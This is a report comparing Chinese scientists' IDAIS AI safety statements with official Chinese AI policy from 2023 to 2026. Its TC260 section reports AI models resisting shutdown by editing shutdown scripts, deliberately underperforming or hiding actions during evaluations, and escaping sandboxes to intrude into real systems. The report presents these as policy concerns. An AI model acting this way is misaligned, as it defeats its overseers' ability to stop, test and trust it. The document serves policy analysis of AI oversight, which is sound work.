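# Chinese scientists' AI safety statements compared with China's official AI policy

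## Who speaks for China on AI safety, and in which documents

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through accident, misuse, or people losing the ability to direct or stop a system. Since 2023, two groups in China have written about it at length. Leading computer scientists and foreign colleagues have signed a series of statements that warn of catastrophe and ask governments to restrain frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Communist Party, the government and its agencies have issued decisions, speeches, diplomatic initiatives and technical standards.

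How much a Chinese statement on AI safety matters depends on who issued it and whom it binds. Writers abroad often read scientists' statements and official ones together. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, quotes China's top leader, Xi Jinping, alongside a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and offers both as signs that China wants to coordinate on AI. The professor cannot commit the state. A speech by Xi carries weight with every official in the country, but it does not by itself tell a company what it must do.

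### The scientists' statements

The joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of five meetings between 2023 and 2026 that each produced a signed text. Four people convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum supports the series and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

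Diplomats would class the meetings as Track II dialogue, talks between non-officials of different countries that are partly meant to inform their governments. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels likens them to the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which helped host one of the meetings, so he has an interest in the comparison.

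The Oxford meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, and its statement came out on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the announcement by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, lists nineteen signatories and three partner organisations: CHAI, the non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation. Four of the signatories worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang HongJiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute.

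The Chinese group was much larger at the second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, which produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Thirteen of about two dozen signatories were from Chinese institutions or companies. All four Chinese signatories from the Oxford meeting signed again. The new signatories included Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua; Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan of the Beijing Academy; and Yang Yaodong of Peking University. The other four came from industry: Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and the investor Tian Suning.

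The Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute hosted the third meeting in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. The meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang signed it, along with Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong and several newcomers, including Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist. It is unclear whether Zhang Ya-Qin signed. IDAIS lists him as a signatory on FAR AI's website, but the Venice list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, a mirror of the series' own site, omits him. A photograph published with Gardels's article shows him at the meeting with the other three conveners, so the omission may be a clerical error.

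The fourth meeting ran in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, the city's large annual industry and diplomatic gathering. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed the statement, which was about AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. Neither Zeng Yi nor Zhou Bowen is listed as a signatory, although Zhou, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the meeting and two of his researchers signed. Two other signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes as a major state-affiliated think tank. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, also signed.

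The group held its fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, hosted by the Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The statement from the meeting addressed AI-assisted attacks. Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, Tsinghua AIR, printed it in English with an official Chinese translation in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names two Chinese signatories, Yao and Zhang.

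Yao signed all five statements, and Zhang Ya-Qin signed at least four. Xue Lan signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements but not the Oxford one, and Zeng Yi signed the first three statements but not the Shanghai one. These differences matter when someone writes that "China's leading scientists" support a proposal, because both the proposals and the signatories changed from one meeting to the next.

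### What a signature shows

A signature shows that a named person with a known post was willing to publicly put their name to the whole text. Because these are consensus statements, it does not show that the signatory chose any particular phrase or thinks every recommendation is equally urgent. It also does not commit the signatory's employer. Zhang Peng signed in Beijing as head of Zhipu, but his signature did not oblige the company to meet the statement's requests to developers.

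The signatories are also not a representative sample of Chinese computer scientists. Organisers gathered people who already cared about AI safety or who might interest others in it. The five texts share many signatories, so they are good evidence of what a small, senior group thinks, but they reveal very little about the views of the thousands of Chinese researchers outside it.

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that the signatories are not just telling foreigners what they want to hear. It draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to wholly Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, and finds prominent scientists expressing similar worries in them.

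The scientists' relation to the state is harder to judge. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue Lan as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. It also counts him, Yao and Fu Ying among the policy entrepreneurs behind the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. People in such positions are unlikely to sign a text that they expect the leadership to find offensive. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's goals for AI as a source of national strength tightly limit what individual scientists and companies can do. Both observations are consistent with the authorities tolerating these statements, which does not mean they agree with them. No IDAIS text was issued on behalf of the Chinese government.

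CnAISDA's publications are more closely tied to the state than IDAIS statements are, but CnAISDA cannot make rules. Its leadership includes Xue Lan, Yao and Zeng Yi. In July 2025, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government".

### Official texts and whom they bind

An official text is a document or speech in the name of the Party, the state, a ministry or a state standards committee. Chinese official texts differ greatly in political weight and in legal force, and the two rankings are separate.

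Decisions of the Party's Central Committee have the most political weight. The Third Plenum Decision of July 2024, a broad reform programme, includes a passage on AI safety. A Party decision binds Party organisations and members. Because Party members run the ministries and provinces, it also sets the state's agenda, and laws and plans usually follow from it. It is not a law, so it does not legally bind private AI companies.

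The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, which bind everyone in China. The State Council's regulations and individual ministries' rules, such as the 2023 interim measures on generative AI services, rank below laws. They bind whoever falls within their scope, and regulators can punish violations. They are the first place to look for what a Chinese developer must do.

State Council plans bind ministries and local governments, which have to turn them into budgets, programmes and eventually rules. The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 is the best-known example. These plans affect companies mostly indirectly, through subsidies, procurement contracts or later regulations.

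A leader's speech has no legal force, and its political weight depends on the speaker. Xi's words guide the whole apparatus. The words of Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranking leader, carry less weight, and an ambassador's carry even less. Publication also matters. Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 was public. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the 2026 World AI Conference, that his fullest earlier remarks on AI came in study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, and that outsiders saw only summaries of these. Li Qiang's speech at the 2025 conference was not published in full.

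Specialists therefore read the summaries, known as readouts, word by word for new phrases. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* identified a spring 2025 readout as the first in which the government spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" in connection with AI. The method is reasonable, though it can read a lot into a drafter's choice of words. In the same DigiChina collection, Samm Sacks of New America describes how companies similarly study officials' careful language at the conference for hints of where policy is going.

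The foreign ministry addresses its AI initiatives to other governments. They set out a position for Chinese diplomats to defend, and they bind no one in China, including developers and regulators. Other Chinese bodies issue the same type of text. During the 2026 conference, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released an initiative on governing AI agents, and the planning agency released an action plan on cooperation in AI development.

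The frameworks of standards committees are more technical and often much more specific. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* places TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, within China's official national standards body. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, with editions in 2024, 2025 and 2026, is voluntary guidance for companies. The committee also drafts formal standards. Some Chinese national standards are mandatory. Most are voluntary, but a voluntary standard can become a requirement in practice once a regulator relies on it. The government also limits the committees' discretion. *Translation Snapshot*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes government guidelines of July 2024 that dictate how China should formulate its AI standards.

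The least authoritative texts are those that a conference issues in its own name or that of its chair. The 2025 World AI Conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and the 2026 conference closed with a text that Jiemian News published as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Such documents show what the Chinese hosts were willing to present to foreign guests, but no one has to carry them out. Observers can easily misjudge their authority. MIRI attributes the 2025 plan to the Foreign Ministry, whose website carries it, but Concordia AI points out that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that no agency is publicly responsible for it.

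### The Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration

China's international position rests on two texts from the autumn of 2023. The first is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023 in his speech at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The same day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented it in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) as a set of proposals on AI development, security and governance. The setting suggests that the intended audience was largely the developing world.

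China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), on its website two days later. Three opening paragraphs describe AI as a source of both opportunity and unpredictable risk and call on all countries to cooperate. Eleven suggestions follow, covering human wellbeing, national sovereignty, the prevention of misuse, equal rights to develop AI, risk testing, privacy, fairness, ethics, consensus in decision-making, technical tools for governance and the representation of developing countries. Nearly every clause is phrased as something "we should" do. The text sets no deadline, names no Chinese agency and provides no penalty. Zhang Jun (2023) sent it to the UN Secretary-General in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, and the United Nations circulated it as a General Assembly document a week later.

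The Bletchley Declaration is the only document on the official side that China did not write alone. The countries at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park, agreed to it on 1 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The Chartered Institute of Export and International Trade counts 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union among those that agreed. The declaration acknowledges that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It has no legal force, but it is a political commitment by the Chinese state, which scientists cannot make by signing a statement. Its wording is a compromise among many governments, which limits what it reveals about Chinese thinking.

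The Initiative was public almost two weeks before the Oxford statement, and the Bletchley Declaration came one day after that statement. Later events are listed below, with conference dates for the scientists' meetings.

| Date | Scientists' statement (main Chinese signatories) | Official text (issuer or speaker) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | | Remarks on AI to the UN Security Council (Ambassador Zhang Jun) |
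| 18 October 2023 | | Global AI Governance Initiative (Xi Jinping; Foreign Ministry) |
| October 2023, published 31 October | Oxford (Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang) | |
| 1 November 2023 | | Bletchley Declaration (China as a state, with other governments) |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing (Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Fu Ying) | |
| July 2024 | | Third Plenum Decision (Party Central Committee) |
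| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice (Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Fu Ying; Zhang Ya-Qin uncertain) | |
| September 2024 | | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 (TC260) |
| November 2024 | | Understanding with President Biden on AI and nuclear weapons (Xi Jinping) |
| 21 January 2025 | | Speech at the World Economic Forum (Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang) |
| April 2025 | | Readout of a study session on AI (Politburo) |
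| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai (Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying) | |
| 26 July 2025 | | Speech at the World AI Conference (Premier Li Qiang); Global AI Governance Action Plan (the conference) |
| September 2025 | | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (TC260) |
| 17–19 April 2026 | London (Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin) | |
| July 2026 | | Speech at the World AI Conference (Xi Jinping, 17 July); Chair's Statement (the conference) |
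| September 2026 | | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (TC260) |

### One word for safety and security

Translation complicates any comparison of these texts because Chinese uses a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and malfunctions, and "security" for protection against enemies. The English version of the Oxford statement calls for outside auditors to evaluate developers' "information security and model safety", while the Chinese version uses *anquan* in both terms (信息安全 and 模型安全).

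Chinese uses the same word for "safety" and "security", and a translator's choice between them can change what a sentence seems to be about. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), excerpts from a Chinese think tank's white paper on AI, says that people have long been concerned about "the security issues and ethical implications of AI", and then mentions the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. "Security issues" suggests hackers or national defence, but Asimov's laws are rules to stop robots from hurting people, so an English writer would have used "safety issues".

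Official English translations of *anquan* differ. The Foreign Ministry's English text of the Initiative uses "security" throughout and never "safety", while TC260 chose "safety" for the English title of its framework. Officials can also use the term to include protecting political order. China Media Project argues that the state's idea of AI safety differs sharply from that of freer societies, citing standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025. An official promise of AI *anquan* may therefore refer to systems that escape human control, but it may just as easily refer to hacked systems or forbidden content, and only the surrounding text can show which.

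### Four degrees of adoption

An idea from the scientists' statements can stand in official Chinese texts at one of four degrees.

- Absent: no official text mentions the idea.
- Named as a concern: an official text mentions the danger or the aim but asks nobody to take a particular measure.
- Recommended: an official text calls for the measure, but a developer who ignores it breaks no rule.
- Binding: a law, regulation or mandatory standard requires the measure, and an authority can enforce it.

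The degree depends on the wording as well as the rank of the text. A danger that Xi mentions in a speech counts as a concern, and a particular remedy he calls for counts as recommended. A Party decision that tells officials to build an oversight system also counts as recommended, despite its political weight, until there is a rule that developers have to obey. The same goes for a voluntary standard, however detailed, and for a declaration that China has signed abroad without writing its terms into domestic law.

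## Warnings that humans could lose control of AI

Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Much of what the scientists ask of governments is based on this danger. If a system might one day resist the people running it, governments have a reason to forbid some behaviour outright, inspect powerful models before release and pay for safety research. By the autumn of 2026 Chinese officials, including Xi Jinping, were using the same word, but specialists disagree about whether the officials mean the same thing by it as the scientists do.

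### Two speeches at the Security Council

Zeng Yi, who spoke as an expert, was one of two Chinese speakers who talked about human survival or human control at the UN Security Council's briefing on AI on 18 July 2023. MIRI quotes his view that AI could replace humankind and cause its extinction, in the short term as well as the long term. He said the long-term risk exists because people have not yet given a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, a practical reason to protect them, and he thought that doing so might take decades. In an interview the following March, he added that such a system would see humans as humans see ants.

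Ambassador Zhang Jun, speaking for the government, called for regulation to keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He asked other countries to prevent risks beyond human control and to test AI throughout its life cycle so that people can "press the stop button at critical moments".

Zeng offered a theory of why humans might lose control of AI, while Zhang stated a requirement that they keep it. Zhang also compared the danger to a bolting horse, which can kill but which people have known how to train and harness for thousands of years. Zhang's call for a stop button likewise assumes that the machine will stop when somebody presses it. Zeng argued that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

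The ambassador spoke three months before the first IDAIS meeting, so Chinese diplomats did not learn of the danger from an IDAIS statement. The warning was already public, as Zeng had earlier that year signed both the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

### The scientists' warnings after Oxford

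The signatories of the October 2023 Oxford statement saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether" (IDAIS, 2023). They listed this after a nearer danger, the misuse of AI by malicious people, and added that even aligned systems, which pursue the goals their designers intended, "could destabilize or disempower existing institutions". They concluded that AI may threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades", and said that making advanced systems safe enough would take immense progress in research.

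The Beijing statement of March 2024 listed misuse and loss of control as sources of catastrophic or even existential risk, and its signatories expected both risks to grow as AI approached or passed human-level intelligence. In Venice that September, the signatories warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all humanity, and said that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist. The wording changed little after Oxford, but two people close to the government, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, were also among the signatories in Beijing and Venice.

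The Shanghai statement of July 2025 narrowed the warning to deception. A month earlier, according to MIRI, Yao had warned that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough, and had asked for attention to "existential risks". Zeng signed neither the Shanghai statement nor the London one of April 2026, but he still held that superintelligence could be catastrophic. In a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that April, he said that nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, or a practical method for doing so.

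### From a diplomatic phrase to a speech by Xi

The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 contains one clause on human control. It asks organisations developing AI to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and to make systems more explainable, predictable and traceable. The clause does not explain how control might be lost. Xi's 2026 speech contains almost the same phrase about human control, so the phrase alone cannot show that official thinking changed in between.

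Chinese experts were more explicit about AI's risks than the leadership during 2025. The Politburo's readout of its April session warned of these risks only in general terms. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo for that session, warned at the World AI Conference in July that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve themselves or their successors, and each improvement makes the next one easier.

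The same gap appeared that November at the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration of China organises. A committee of experts there published a report, led by Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, that included scenarios in which people lose control as AI approaches superintelligence. The official readouts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* concluded that experts, not yet top leaders, were driving discussion of such risks at the conference.

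In January 2026, the Politburo held a study session on future technologies. At these sessions, the top leaders hear from an expert and then Xi speaks. Rebecca Arcesati writes in DigiChina's forum that Xi warned about loss of control at this one. Because he was speaking about future technologies as a whole, the session is weak evidence of his views on AI in particular.

His address in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), is stronger evidence. The second of its four main points was that AI must be "secure and controllable". Xi asked governments to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and to make sure that it "is always under human control". He also called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which the next section covers. Near the end he said that with AI "advancing at a staggering speed", governments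 must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

Arcesati says this is Xi's first known mention of a loss of control specific to AI. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was struck by where the risks came in the speech, because leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks or to a brief catch-all sentence. Lu adds that Xi had given AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days earlier.

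The speech was still mostly about development, cooperation and help for poorer countries. Xi referred to loss of control in one phrase near the end and did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Like Zhang Jun three years earlier, he compared AI to a horse, but his was a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

Other officials soon repeated the new wording. In September 2026, journalists asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about American researchers who feared that AI could kill everyone. According to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026), he called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and said that China takes inherent and secondary risks seriously. He did not endorse the researchers' forecast.

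### The TC260 framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework had already used Xi's terms "inherent" and "secondary". Each version of the framework sorts AI risks into categories and matches them with technical and managerial responses.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by their source. Inherent risks lie in the model, algorithm, data or computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use AI badly or maliciously, or when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence, goes wrong at work. Secondary risks are the wider effects on society, nature, culture and ethics, including AI escaping human control. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 1.0 concentrated on inherent and application risks and that version 2.0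 added secondary ones.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, with a research academy, one of the regulator's own technical centres, other institutes and companies. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to version 2.0. Chinese companies can therefore learn what worries their regulator from a framework that their own engineers may have helped to write.

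The framework is not law, but Wen compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies' conduct, and he thought following it would also win companies more trust from their customers. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework, but they expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives another reason for the yearly updates, which is that the framework lets the regulator keep its influence without new binding rules, which it has been in no hurry to issue since its rules on generative AI.

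The passages on loss of control have changed with each version. The first two rows below, which cover versions 1.0 and 2.0, are based on *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

| Version | The danger | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control | A future possibility that the drafters could not rule out |
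| 2.0 (September 2025) | AI's intelligence might leap suddenly and further than anyone expected, after which it obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power | Still in the future, but it could come without warning |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Models take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their abilities and refuse instructions; AI that improves itself may outrun human prediction and control | Tests and real incidents have already shown some of the behaviour, and self-improvement has begun to show |

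Version 2.0 also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to Sheehan and Singer, an appendix told developers to build human control into critical stages of AI systems so that people keep the final decision. The drafters also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A later interpretation on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, and referred to AI "breaking loose". Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, called the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in that version.

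The main change in version 3.0 is that it describes part of the danger as already present. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, TC260 cites industry reports of three kinds of behaviour. Some models kept working after being ordered to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation. Models have also broken out of test environments and intruded into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last example resembles the July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

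TC260 concludes from these reports that such behaviour could make safety constraints fail and allow models to evade human intervention. This calls into question whether people can interrupt an AI system and whether they can trust its safety tests. The scientists expressed a similar concern in their Shanghai statement. TC260's conclusion is also relevant to Zhang Jun's 2023 remark about a stop button, since a model that rewrites its shutdown script has disabled that button.

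The passage on recursive self-improvement is more cautious. In the preface, the committee says AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of learning, optimising and recursively improving itself. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what humans can predict and control, but it does not call here for a slowdown or for a halt to any particular kind of research.

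Version 3.0 also repeats much of Xi's speech. The drafters present their work as an attempt to answer four "questions of the times" that Xi had posed in Shanghai two months earlier, and the principle on loss of control reuses his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The framework and the speech should therefore not count as two independent signs of official concern. But the technical detail on deception and shutdown comes from the committee, because the speech contains nothing like it.

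### Disputed meanings of control

The simplest interpretation is that China's leaders have come to share the scientists' worry. The best evidence is TC260's use of the term "loss of control", which it illustrates with examples that AI safety researchers abroad would recognise. The term is narrower than "controllable" (可控), which officials had long used to describe the technology they wanted. Concordia AI once took the appearance of "controllable" in a 2025 essay as a hint of concern about loss of control, but this was weak evidence because the word can apply to almost anything. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised", according to The Standard's edit of the Reuters report, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

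Arcesati is more doubtful. She notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks Xi's "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems that go wrong, but she does not think it is clear from the speech or other signals that the leadership is concerned about alignment as safety researchers abroad use the term. She sees the distinction between inherent and secondary risks as one cue that Xi might be worried about flaws in how models are designed.

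Version 3.0 of TC260's framework lists deception and refusal of instructions among the inherent risks, which is consistent with Arcesati's suggestion. But the same category includes false answers, biased training data, stolen model files and foreign governments cutting off supplies of chips and software, so an official who speaks of "inherent risks" may mean any of these.

The political reading has a solid basis in Chinese law. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect that to change. In this sense, a chatbot that discusses a forbidden subject is out of control even if it does exactly what its user asked. This political worry can also exist alongside the worry that humans will lose control of AI. Sheehan and Singer describe one of the Party's fears as AI escaping human control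 "and therefore the party's". A leadership that insists on controlling every powerful institution has reason to dislike AI that ignores orders, even without a theory of superintelligence.

In the cybersecurity interpretation, the danger comes largely from hostile or badly contained AI agents. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. His warning concerns foreign tools, whether people or AI direct them. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, had called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes, the closed environments used to test them, and attack real systems. Her warning was not limited to foreign models. A month earlier Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed the sandbox of Britain's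 AI Security Institute. Wang's concern overlaps with the scientists' fear, since a model that breaks out of its test environment has literally escaped control, though not necessarily for long.

The third alternative concerns human judgement. The day before Xi spoke, the Party's main theoretical journal published an essay that Arcesati sees as a sign of a wider definition of control that includes preserving people's judgement, agency and power. She contrasts this with Western debates, which emphasise existential risk from superintelligence. The Oxford statement makes this contrast less sharp, because its signatories feared that even well-behaved AI could disempower existing institutions. A Party theorist and an Oxford signatory could agree that people might hand too much over to AI, while disagreeing completely about which institutions deserve protection.

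TC260's use of the term "loss of control" does not by itself show that it is warning about humans losing control of AI. In version 3.0, the term covers both an agent that misbehaves and a single robot whose failure spreads through a group of machines in a warehouse or factory. An earlier 90-page TC260 report on AI agents dealt mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* cites the report's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and provide ways of intervening as signs of some concern about human control, but these measures also help against ordinary faults.

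In November 2025 CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, published an AI safety report that ranks risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. According to Concordia AI, risks that are both severe and already visible in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but do less damage. CAICT gave "medium-low priority" to self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It judged the possible harm very high but the near-term likelihood low and the technology immature, and it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

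The first edition of CAICT's AI safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI, a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI. The update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. However, a 2025 CAICT report that Ding translated still lists failures of value alignment among the "unknown risks" of more capable models.

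CAICT's ranking is more compatible with the scientists' warnings than it seems. Two CAICT researchers had signed the Shanghai statement four months earlier, and a person can believe that a disaster is possible and terrible without expecting it soon. The disagreement is over what to do while the likelihood is uncertain. CAICT in effect multiplies severity by likelihood, so a low likelihood lowers even extinction in its ranking. The Oxford signatories wanted developers of the most advanced models to show that their systems were safe before releasing them, a requirement that would apply however remote the danger looked.

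The ranking may be out of date. CAICT based it on a low near-term likelihood, but ten months later TC260 was citing reports of models that refused to shut down and broke into real systems. An analyst at CAICT could reply that these are failures of limited systems, which engineers can fix, and that an AI able to resist all human efforts to stop it is as remote as before. Version 3.0 does not settle the question. It treats the observed failures as a practical problem for developers and the possibility of an unstoppable AI as something to watch.

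The official texts show only that by 2026 Chinese regulators accepted that AI systems sometimes act against instructions, and that Xi wanted ways to keep this from getting worse. None of his published words show that he expects a superintelligence to threaten human survival, the danger Zeng described to the Security Council in 2023. As The Standard reports, policymakers in China have generally treated AI as powerful but governable, with risks that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. Lu notes that as Chinese models approach the frontier, leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they have the same concerns. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic and whether action will follow.

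### Measures against loss of control

China had officially named loss of control over AI as a concern by July 2023, when its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke at the Security Council. Official remedies came later. In September 2025, version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework recommended specific ones, such as circuit breakers and human control over final decisions.

In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Straits Times reports that, under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. Reuters describes these as requirements. The guidelines carry more authority than a standards committee's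 advice because three government bodies issued them, but they too are only recommendations.

By September 2026, China had no binding rule aimed specifically at loss of control. The closest thing to one was a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which China had begun to draft and which Tse expected to be the first of its kind in the world. The standard would apply to systems that already cause trouble, and its final text will determine whether Chinese developers must be able to stop an agent that resists shutdown.

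## The Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight

The Party promised a system for overseeing AI safety in half a sentence of the Third Plenum Decision. The Central Committee adopted the Decision at its meeting of 15 to 18 July 2024, two years before Xi spoke of loss of control in Shanghai. Officials have since made the promise somewhat more specific, mostly by adding AI to China's existing systems for handling disasters and cyberattacks. The scientists who met in Venice seven weeks after the Decision wanted governments to have authorities that could detect and deal with dangerous AI, so the clause is a natural point of comparison between their position and official policy.

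### The wording of the clause

In *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), the CPC Central Committee promises to strengthen the cybersecurity system and, in the official English text, to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The promise is in the chapter on national security, at the end of paragraph 51, on public security governance. It follows measures on disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biosafety. The decision does not define the dangers of AI or name an agency.

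The Chinese phrase is 建立人工智能安全监管制度. *Anquan* (安全) can mean safety or security, and the phrase does not make clear which. *Jianguan* (监管) covers both supervision and regulation and is stronger than the English "oversight". *Zhidu* (制度) means a system of settled rules and procedures and rarely refers to an office with a staff.

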